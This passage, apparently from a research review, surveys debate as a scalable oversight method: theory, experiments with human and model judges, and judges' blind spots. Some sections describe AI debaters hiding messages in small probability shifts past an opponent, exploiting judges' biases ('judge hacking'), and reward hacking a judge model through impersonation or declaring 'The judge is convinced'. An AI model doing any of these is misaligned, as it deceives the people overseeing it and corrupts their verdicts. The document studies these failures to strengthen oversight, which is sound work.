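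Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on ten subclaims all being true, and both debaters know that one is false but not which. Bob can state that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. His estimates imply that Alice's conclusion is certainly wrong, but she will struggle to show that any of the ten figures is far off, because any subclaim she picks is probably true, and 90% is close to the right estimate for a true claim.

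But Bob could also defeat good arguments in the same way. The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win holds only if she can answer every subquestion that might come up and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to change sides to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead requires all of 100 subclaims to be true, a single change overturns it, so ρ is 100.

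If Alice has no stable argument for a claim, the protocol rejects it even when it is true. The protection against a dishonest Alice does not require stability, but it holds only on average over many questions, so some false claims may be accepted. Bob's work also grows roughly eightfold with each subclaim added to a step. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an incorrect definition of stability.

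The drawback for an overseer who wants to learn about unforeseen errors is that Alice can lose without anyone finding out which subclaim was false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that can find one. Bob chooses a subclaim at random, with odds that he calculates from the structure of the argument. In the drug example, he would draw one of the studies that Alice lists as supportive. If most studies do not support the drug, at least a quarter of those on her list must be wrong, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a wrong one. If she claims that only 50 out of 99 studies support the drug, he might have to check all 50. The rules therefore let him object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

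If an argument has d levels of subclaims, each with a sensitivity of at most ρ, a single run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would catch the false claim with 95% probability. If every claim in this example split into 99 subclaims, checking everything would take 970,299 questions.

Bob doesn't need to suspect where the error is, as long as he understands how the argument fits together. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer human questions than theirs if it can only ask humans for judgements and not examine how they reach them.

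This is the closest the theory comes to a promise about errors nobody foresaw, but it relies more on random checks than on competition between debaters. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. They remove the opponent and have a single untrusted model prove its result to the judge. One version works if the result would stay the same after changes to a small fraction of the human answers behind it, because the judge can then check a sample of those answers. Their method and Li's each cover cases the other doesn't, but both catch hidden errors by requiring arguments whose outcome no small error can change.

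### When the judge's own answers are wrong

All these protocols take human answers as the truth, so a "false" subclaim is one that a human would reject if asked. If people wrongly believe that the position of the diaphragm is a sign of COVID-19, Bob cannot expose the flaw in an argument based on it, because the final check will confirm that belief.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considered this weakness in a 2025 outline of how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The institute expects random human errors to cancel out during training, but not systematic ones. Trial debates on questions with known answers could measure some systematic errors, and researchers could look for familiar biases on other questions. But the institute concedes that there may be biases nobody knows about.

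Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a rule to protect the verdict from such errors without anyone having to identify them. Irving assumes that the human's answers to individual questions, H, are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a probability distribution μ, and that nobody knows which answers are wrong.

Before the arguments begin, Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks certain questions for rejection. Whenever the debate turns on a marked question, Bob may replace the human answer with any answer he likes. His only limit is that

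Pr[R(x) = 1] ≤ ε for x drawn from μ,

so he can mark no more questions than humans are assumed to get wrong.

If a false claim depends on people's mistaken answers, Bob can mark exactly the questions they get wrong and restore the right answers. But he can also mark questions that people answer correctly. Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to errors on any ε-fraction of questions.

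For example, let ε be 2%, and let μ give equal weight to 10,000 general questions about how to read chest X-rays. Alice claims that a patient has COVID-19. Suppose that only the 150 questions about the diaphragm could support her claim. Bob's classifier marks all of them. They make up 1.5% of the total, which is within his 2% limit, so he can rewrite all 150 answers, and Alice loses whichever of them she relies on.

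Now suppose that any one of 300 other questions, about the lungs themselves, would also support her claim. Bob would have to mark 450 questions, but he may mark only 200. In the version Irving describes, Alice knows which questions Bob has marked, so she can build her argument on one of the others and win.

| Questions that could support Alice | If people are wrong about the diaphragm | If people are right about the diaphragm |
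|---|---|---|
| Diaphragm only (1.5%) | Alice loses | Alice loses |
| Diaphragm (1.5%) and lungs (3%) | Alice wins | Alice wins |

The two columns are identical, so an overseer cannot learn from the verdict whether people are wrong about the diaphragm. The rule makes an unknown error tolerable, because the error alone can no longer make a false claim win. But Bob never has to show that the answers he replaces are mistaken, so the rule does not reveal the error, and it also rejects true claims whose support is narrow.

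An overseer could still study Bob's classifiers for leads. If Bob kept marking questions about the diaphragm, a hospital could ask specialists whether its reviewers were right about those questions. But the specialists would have to find any error themselves, because Bob marks whatever Alice's argument depends on most. His choice is evidence that the argument has narrow support, not that it contains an error.

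The rule also requires foresight from Bob. A complete classifier is too large to write down, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, made before the arguments start. The protocol resets Cliff between questions and tests him on questions drawn from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff must therefore have worked out in advance what to reject, which Irving admits could be very hard. If the debaters have limited computing power, Bob may also be confined to sets of questions with a compact description, such as "mentions the diaphragm". He could then miss human errors that have no common theme.

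### Two per cent of which questions?

An error rate of 2% means little unless we know which distribution of questions μ refers to. It could be the natural distribution, the questions people ordinarily face, or the induced distribution, the questions trained debaters bring to them. Suppose reviewers get 1.5% of ordinary questions wrong, all of them about the diaphragm. If Alice learns in training that arguments about the diaphragm succeed, the questions reviewers get wrong might come to make up 60% of those in debates, which would raise the error rate there to 60%, far above the assumed limit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls this kind of exploitation of human biases "judge hacking".

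A low error rate is more plausible on the natural distribution than on the induced one. Developers can always observe the induced distribution, but they may not know the natural one, and then they cannot check that Bob is staying within his limit.

In a comment on Irving's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose a value for ε, since many questions have no known true answer to compare with the human one. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could answer some of the questions again, which would give an idea of the error rate if μ is known. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until debate stops producing useful work, then lower it a little. Irving acknowledged that this second method sets ε by what is competitive, not by what is safe. Only the first method could uncover actual mistakes, and it doesn't need an opponent.

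Dai also doubted that many claims have arguments robust enough to win. He imagined a debate about one computer program, with the human replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given program will ever stop running. The questions relevant to that one program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. If Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the program, he can mark every relevant question, and Alice can win only by proving her answer without the oracle. Irving did not address this in his reply.

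The objection seems to apply to medical debates too. The X-ray example avoids it only because its questions are general. Questions about one patient's scan would make up a tiny share of any natural distribution, so Bob could rewrite the answers to all of them, however varied Alice's evidence was.

### Honest arguments with a hidden aim

Even if a debate reaches the right verdict through true statements, Alice may be able to choose which true statements to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines how she could use that freedom. In its example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, but Alice also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can prove that the bridge is unsafe with evidence that also points to poor maintenance. Bob has no false statement to attack, and the judge is not asked to decide what caused the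 damage.

The mathematical result concerns the doubly-efficient protocol with random human answers, where Alice reports a probability at each step. She can shift every report slightly in a direction that depends on the hidden message. Each shift is too small for Bob to challenge successfully and barely changes her chance of winning, but over enough rounds the transcript can reveal a substantial part of the message.

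As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average deviation over a run of recent rounds. Over 100 rounds, this would detect a steady shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one a single-round check can detect. It requires more work from the judge, and it is designed for shifts that persist in one direction, so it would not stop Alice from choosing her evidence about the bridge selectively.

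## Have debates exposed shortcuts in practice?

Debate experiments have produced almost no direct evidence about shortcuts, because they usually record only whether the judge reaches the right answer. They show when a critic can alert a judge to an error the judge had not thought of. A few other systems use debate to examine features themselves, in health data or images.

### What debate experiments measure

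In an influential early design, the debaters have read a long passage and the judge has not. The debaters argue for different answers to a question about the passage and support them with short quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used this design. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human and AI judges in experiments were more accurate with debate than with a single consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have quoted.

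So an opponent can bring out a fact that the judge lacks. But in these experiments the debaters could read the fact in a text, whereas a shortcut may not be written down anywhere. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. This suggests that some of the benefit came from retrieving evidence, not from better checking. Earlier experiments on mathematics, code and logic, where a weak judge could see the whole problem, found smaller gains or none.

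Accuracy after a debate is also hard to interpret if the judge already knew the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* accounts for this by considering judges' beliefs before the debate. Debate also rewards models for persuading the judge, which may not be the same as being right, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. A debater who has noticed a real shortcut has no reason to mention it if another objection will persuade the judge more easily. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* cautions that debate may not draw out everything the debaters know, because the best arguments on both sides may be too complex for the judge to follow.

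### When the critic knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads the solution and decides whether it agrees. Both then give two speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. This baseline is fairer than the older one because the proposer never has to defend an answer assigned to it.

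The problems were 976 competitive programming tasks from the CodeContests+ dataset and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning with grid patterns. The researchers could check every verdict because a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, and a puzzle solution counts as correct if it matches the hidden grid exactly.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. The F1 for incorrect solutions combines how often a judge was right when it called a solution incorrect with the share of incorrect solutions it caught. The F1 for correct solutions works the same way. The table shows how much debate raised macro-F1 compared with consultancy and, based on a review of transcripts, how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

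| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

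Debate helped in the first three pairings, and the small differences in the other two could easily be chance. The size of the gain depended partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, mainly because consultancy did better. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain in their account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that the original prompt had encouraged scepticism, which led the judge to reject many correct solutions.

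Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions that it rejected stayed roughly the same. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* pointed out that two judges can have different F1 scores even if both are guessing. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who approves half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one who approves 90% at random has about 0.40. The steady rejection rate for correct solutions helps to answer this objection, because a guessing judge who merely became stricter would also have rejected more of them.

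Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of simply accepting and summarising them. To measure the critic's advantage, they compared the accuracy of its agree-or-disagree decisions with that of a judge that saw only the problem and the solution. The critic was slightly worse than this judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the weaker Qwen pairing.

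Debate failed in two of the five pairings, even though the debaters' model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five. The debaters solved 60–74% of the problems on their own and scored 76–91% when they checked solutions. These results don't fit the more familiar explanation that a critic helps whenever the debaters' model has this advantage, as models often do.

Five pairings are too few to separate the two conditions, since both held in the three successes and both failed in the other two. They also cannot rule out that general capability explains the difference. The researchers call the pattern a hypothesis that fits their own results. They also observed that more capable judges tended to check claims more, so newer models may meet the second condition more easily.

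### A bug the judge had not thought of

In one successful debate, the programming task was to construct a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's program treated a request as impossible only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. A star-shaped tree achieves this sum, because the root's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 nodes is a subtree of size one.

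Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the task and one trivial case, then accepted the program. With a critic, the transcript contained the correct bound and a case where the program fails. The judge derived the bound itself and traced the input n = 3, s = 3. No tree fits that input, because the sum must be at least 5. The judge then rejected the program.

Nobody had planted this bug, and the judge had not thought to test for it, so it is good evidence that an opponent can expose an error the judge did not anticipate. But it was an ordinary error in a single program, and one input was enough to demonstrate it.

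In another task, the critic correctly pointed out that the program failed at n = 0, though it gave the right result for every n from 1 upwards. The judge rejected the objection with high confidence. It had drawn up a table of checks that showed the program handling n = 0 as a special case, but the code contained no such case and would have printed 4.

These results suggest that for a debate to reveal a flaw that only the critic can see, the critic must state the flaw as a claim the judge can check, and the judge must check it. A claim about a shortcut is hard to check from a transcript, because the judge would have to run the model on altered inputs.

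The judge will probably miss any flaw that the critic misses. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores ended up within 3 points of the critics' own, so debate relayed the critics' assessments and added little. When critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions and seldom reported faults that weren't there. The critic was also a copy of the proposer, so it was likely to share the proposer's shortcuts.

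### Is it the contest that helps?

The back-and-forth between the debaters seems to have contributed little. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, scores in the three successful pairings did not change significantly, and the verdicts matched those from full debates in 94–99% of cases. The theoretical protocols use repeated rounds to narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it, but in these debates the critic's first message usually already contained a point the judge could check.

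On the code tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap with debate. Further arguments for a solution did not make up for the lack of an independent opinion on whether it was right.

The researchers also let the critic agree with the proposer and did not train it to win. Another comment on *When does debate help a weak judge?* called the set-up a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and the reply conceded that this form of debate is not adversarial. The results are therefore better evidence for independent criticism than for competition. They also don't show what would happen if models were trained against each other, since every debate took place at test time. Training might teach debaters to use the later rounds better, or to mislead the judge more effectively.

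The debaters argued in ordinary prose, without the strict rules of the theoretical protocols. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### Right answers with nonsensical steps

In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the correct final answer through steps that made no sense. To test whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers tried olympiad problems published within the previous few months, but the models still gave correct answers with nonsensical steps. The researchers concluded that the written steps did not reflect how the models had reached their answers.

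The judge only had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so a critic who exposed a nonsensical step gave the judge no reliable evidence about the verdict and could even lead it to reject a correct answer. The researchers think debate about final answers fails in this situation. They suggest grading solutions against a rubric instead, so that individual steps count. Their June 2026 rewrite of *When does debate help a weak judge?* adds a mathematics setting, which they present as further support for their findings.

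The pilot did not establish what had produced the correct answers, so it did not reveal a shortcut.

Elasky and colleagues also ran debates on BigCodeBench, another collection of programming tasks. The transcripts exposed mismatches between what some tasks asked for and what their tests accepted. The researchers audited these mismatches and built a revised benchmark, BCB+. They describe this as a side effect, so the faults can reasonably be called unanticipated. But the faults were in the benchmark, not in a model's reasoning, and the judges' verdicts alone would not have revealed them.

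The researchers hope that debate will eventually expose hidden confounders in experiments and hidden causal assumptions in research proposals. Their experiments did not test this, and such debates may have no test suite to check the verdict against.

### A critic with a list of suspects

One system does use debate to look for spurious features. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDaS, a group of AI agents that searches data from smartwatches, phones and blood tests for biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a health condition. After a candidate has gone through statistical tests, a critic agent looks for reasons to reject it and a defender agent argues for keeping it. An orchestrator agent then decides.

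Features that are disguised copies of the target are a particular danger in such a search. One of the targets was HOMA-IR, a measure of insulin resistance that doctors calculate from fasting glucose and fasting insulin. A feature based on glucose will predict this score very well, but only because glucose is part of the score, so a doctor learns nothing new from it.

In the main example, the candidate was the square of a patient's glucose level. It passed 10 of the 11 statistical checks, and the defender argued for keeping it because it seemed to improve predictions so much. The audit found that it was a transformed version of a variable the system was supposed to exclude, and the orchestrator rejected it.

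Such features can have a large effect. Kim and colleagues evaluated predictions using R², the share of variation in the target that a model explains. In a preliminary test without these safeguards, disguised copies raised R² for insulin resistance to 0.963, compared with 0.389 for the full system. But that test also omitted a separate analysis that checks whether candidates overlap with the target.

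When they removed only the debate, very little changed:

| Dataset | Measure | Full system | Without debate | Candidates kept, with and without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, 7,497 adults | R² | 0.228 | 0.228 | 35, 46 |
| Depression, 497 students | AUC | 0.694 | 0.694 | 48, 48 |
| Insulin resistance, 1,078 adults | R² | 0.389 | 0.407 | 49, 42 |

Kim and colleagues reply that R² would not show the benefit of debate, because debate filters the candidates after the system has fitted its models. It therefore affects which findings the system reports, not how well the models predict. This is a reasonable defence, but it also means that the debate cannot have kept R² from rising to 0.963. The overlap analysis more likely did. The number of candidates does not clearly show a benefit either, since removing the debate raised it in one dataset, lowered it in another and left it unchanged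 in the third. Some of this variation may be chance, because each run generates its own candidates.

The critic was also told what to look for. Kim and colleagues don't quote its prompts, but they say its assignment covered leakage of the target, overfitting, overlap with existing measures, confounding and physiological implausibility. Under leakage, they name squares, logarithms and rankings of excluded variables. The critic's overlap analysis calculates the rank correlation between each candidate and every excluded variable, and flags any above 0.85 in either direction. Squaring positive numbers does not change their order, so glucose and its square have a rank correlation of exactly 1.

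The designers had therefore listed this disguise before the search began. They had named squares as well as the broader category, so the disguise was not even a new instance of that category. A short program could have found it without any debate between agents.

The critic's other interventions were similar. It challenged the ratio of triglycerides to HDL cholesterol, a familiar sign of metabolic risk, because doctors already measure both. It also warned that some shared cause might explain the link between nighttime use of social apps and depression. This warning is sensible, but it applies to almost any correlation and does not identify a particular confounder. The system kept nighttime app use as a hypothesis for further study.

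### What one clinician noticed

A human reviewer raised a problem with one feature that had passed every check. The feature, the system's leading candidate for depression, was variation in how long a person sleeps from night to night. It had a 0.252 correlation with the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that measures the severity of depression. The researchers asked 12 physicians and physicians in training to rate the candidates. Eleven gave this one 4 or 5 out of 5 for validity. The other gave it 1 because the questionnaire includes a question about sleep. The feature may therefore partly predict the answer to that question instead of depression more generally.

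Kim and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. Their critic was supposed to look for such problems, but its threshold of 0.85 suited near-copies of the target, and a feature that overlaps with one item of a questionnaire can correlate much more weakly with the total score. The clinician's objection is a new instance of a category that the designers had already named, so it ranks above the discovery of squared glucose. The clinician knew what the questionnaire asks and did not need an opponent to point out the problem.

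The evidence is firmer for two of the system's ordinary statistical checks, one that adjusts for demographic differences and one that compares men with women. Kim and colleagues applied these checks to part of the data on adults with depression scores, then examined the features that passed in the rest of the data. The share of features whose association appeared again rose by 3.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points when they discarded the same number of features at random. They did not run a comparable test of the debate.

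### Debates about images

Irving and his co-authors included a small experiment with images in their 2018 proposal for debate. The judge was a classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When two players who could see the whole image argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%.

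The players could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them, so an honest player could counter a misleading selection with better evidence. The experiment shows that competition can help a judge who sees very little. But the players argued about which digit was in the image, not about the reasoning of a model that had classified it. No player had to say what the judge relied on or whether that was a good reason, so the result does not qualify for any grade of shortcut discovery.

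*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) applies debate to a trained classifier. The method builds a simplified copy of the classifier that represents images through a limited set of visual patterns for each class. One agent argues for the classifier's first choice of class, and another argues for its second. They take turns presenting a pattern, which the method shows as a region of the image. Each agent learns to select patterns that increase confidence in its position. The exchange ends when the agents agree or when new patterns add little information.

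Kori and colleagues tested the method on pictures of animal and human faces. Among other things, they measured how often the simplified copy, using only the patterns from a debate, gave the same answer as the original classifier. For one type of network with normal training, the answers matched for 99% of the animal faces and 96% of the human faces. Four standard explanation methods scored between 54% and 74%. The debates therefore preserved more of the information needed to reproduce the classifier's decisions, but this does not show that a person could recognise a bad reason among the patterns.

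In the study's "biased" condition, the researchers switched the labels of 10% of the images at random. Random switches do not connect the wrong labels with any particular feature, such as a background or a tag, so there was no planted shortcut for the debates to reveal. The agents agreed more often in this condition. For the same type of network, agreement rose from 24% to 44% on animal faces and from 42% to 54% on human faces. An overseer might take such a rise as a sign that something was wrong with the training data, but would not learn what.

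The method could in principle point to a shortcut before anyone suspected it, but someone would still have to recognise it as a shortcut and confirm it with a counterfactual test. Kori and colleagues suggest that experts could help interpret the patterns, and they leave for future work the question of whether these debates can uncover shortcuts.

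## What happens when the judge has the same blind spot?

Debaters are rewarded for persuading the judge, so a debater may not mention a real shortcut if the judge would not count it as a fault. Suppose two debaters argue over whether a hospital should buy a chest X-ray classifier, and the one opposing the purchase has noticed that the classifier relies on the patient's posture. If the judge would accept this objection with probability 0.1, but a complaint about the developers' inexperience with probability 0.4, the opponent is more likely to win with the complaint, even though it proves nothing.

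Both debaters can also gain from arguing about a cue that the judge wrongly trusts. If the judge believes that a blurred heart outline is a sign of COVID-19, one debater will argue that the outline in a scan is blurred and the other that it is clear. The second debater could argue that the outline is irrelevant, but it is harder to convince a judge who firmly believes otherwise. The judge may then hear a long argument about the outline without learning that it is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

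Some blind spots are easier to fix because the judge only lacks information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a judge model that flagged an error once it could see the three passages behind the answer. An opponent could have quoted those passages. A judge's mistaken idea of what counts as a fault is harder to correct. Irving proposed a rule that lets one debater overwrite a small share of human answers. This protects the verdict but doesn't reveal the mistake.

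Training can make the problem worse. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that when developers train AI systems to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The same reasoning applies to debaters trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with feedback from a judge model, gives some evidence for this. A model that argued unopposed learned tricks such as impersonation and declaring "The judge is convinced". Adding an opponent helped. Training with a weakened judge, a critic's reply and a rebuttal led to nearly the same accuracy as training with a stronger judge and the critic's reply alone. But in both cases the judge's verdicts became less reliable during training, at a similar rate.

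### Rhetoric that sways people

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether debaters can exploit cues that people wrongly trust. It used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. A model then rewrote one side's later speeches in one of four ways: repeatedly returning to the facts that side had presented first (anchoring), using more words, adding technical jargon, or relying on a fallacy such as a straw man. There were 68 debates in total, including four unaltered ones. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

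The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Side A received an estimated 69% of the votes when its own speeches were altered and 52% when side B's were, and the shift is half that difference. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra words, but none was statistically significant on its own.

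Side A, which always spoke first, won 70.8% of the votes in unaltered debates. Its share was 66.9% when its own speeches were altered and 49.7% when side B's were altered. The rhetoric therefore seems to have helped only the second speaker, but the baseline is uncertain because only 72 people read an unaltered debate.

Liu and colleagues also screened the debates in advance, keeping an altered version only if it moved at least one of six judge models towards the altered side and moved none away from it. The result therefore applies to rhetoric selected for its effect rather than to ordinary debates, though training debaters to win would also select for effective rhetoric. More seriously, they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent could object to the fallacy or the jargon. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these techniques, but it did not test whether an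 opponent would expose them.

The participants rarely noticed the techniques. Of 194 written explanations of verdicts in altered debates, 13 alluded to a bias, and eight of those 13 participants had still voted for the altered side. When the researchers asked directly, 55% of people who had read an altered debate reported bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an unaltered one. People who correctly identified the altered side had voted for it less often than the rest (48% compared with 63%). However, they answered this question after voting, so some may simply have called the side they had rejected biased.

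Participants who based their verdict on an inconsistency in the story or testimony seemed harder to sway. Only two of these eight chose the altered side, compared with 63% of the others. But all eight had read the easiest of the four stories, so this is weak evidence that looking for contradictions protects a judge.

A judge can see the right clue and still dismiss it. In a story about a stolen necklace, marks in the carpet pointed to a guest in sharp heels, while an innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets. One participant mentioned both clues but found the pockets more persuasive, after reading a debate in which the colonel's accuser had the wordier speeches. Among participants who explained their verdict on this story, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with four of the other 16.

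### Looking for confirmation

A judge who knows a model's answer may adopt its mistakes. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined that experiment in *Confirmation Bias*. On the test of factual knowledge, conversations that led to a correct answer averaged 4.5 human turns, compared with 5.6 for the others, and people did best when they sent no messages at all. These results seem to conflict with the original researchers' view that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

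Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone, but it cannot catch the model's errors on subjects the person does not know. The evidence is only suggestive, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear in a second task about long stories that participants had too little time to read.

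In the first of their own two experiments, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who could only talk to the model were right 69% of the time. Those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model's own score.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received GPT-4's own list of points to investigate. They were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have been right 75% of the time.

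When GPT-4 was wrong, the research made participants more confident in its answer. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided", one wrote. Someone checking a model for an unanticipated shortcut faces a similar danger, because a search that finds no fault can look like evidence that there is none. Experts found at least one useful point in GPT-4's list for each of its 12 wrong answers, but they thought only 39% of the points on those lists would lead a layperson towards the truth, and participants could not tell which ones.

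These experiments tested simple forms of help, not debates over several rounds. Recchia and colleagues say the null results reveal little about how promising better methods are for overseeing models more capable than their judges.

### Debates that helped biased judges

Debates over several rounds have produced better results. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. In each session, a participant questioned either two debaters or a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debaters and consultants were all copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources.

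Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The next table shows the percentage of judges who changed their answer, separately for those who were right at first and those who were wrong.

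| Initial confidence | Right to wrong: debate | Right to wrong: consultancy | Wrong to right: debate | Wrong to right: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.8 | 40.7 | 61.5 | 53.6 |
| Moderate | 20.2 | 35.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 |
| High | 13.1 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 41.9 |

Compared with consultancy, debate significantly reduced changes of mind for the worse at every level of confidence, but it did not significantly increase changes for the better at any level. Its advantage therefore came mainly from protecting correct beliefs against a misleading adviser. Confidently wrong people, who most resemble a judge with a blind spot, changed their minds in only a third of debates.

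*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives more direct evidence of correction. The researchers chose ten little-known topics in science and technology, and arranged for about half the participants to hold a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but did not improve with a single consultant (51.3% to 48.8%). Since the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, part of its rise may be a return to the average. Another group read a debate on one claim and then judged a related one, and its accuracy of 58.4% was not significantly better than chance.

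Confident judges were right more often in this study. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, however, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, so an overseer can't rely on a judge's confidence to rule out a blind spot.

In both encouraging studies, debaters supplied facts that contradicted a false belief, and the judges could recognise those facts as relevant. Neither study tested whether a debater could persuade a judge to stop trusting a bad kind of evidence, which a debater may have to do to expose a shortcut.

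### Model judges and mixed panels

Model judges gave less consistent results in the October 2026 study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a false general belief. For these judges, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. With a single consultant, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 11% to 21%. The beliefs were somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the models to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if they met strong reasons. Some models may have seen the truth and still answered from the assigned point of view. Rahman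 and colleagues had more success with model judges that imitated particular people. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

Adding judges does little good if they all make the same mistake. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, increasing a panel from three model judges to seven did not significantly improve its accuracy. Differences between the judges did matter. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer during discussion in 16.5% of cases, but gave up a wrong one in only 8.6%. In mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion tended to move minority judges towards the correct answer. The judges in the mixed panels differed in both model and assigned persona, and the study does not show which difference helped.

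### Models that make the same mistakes

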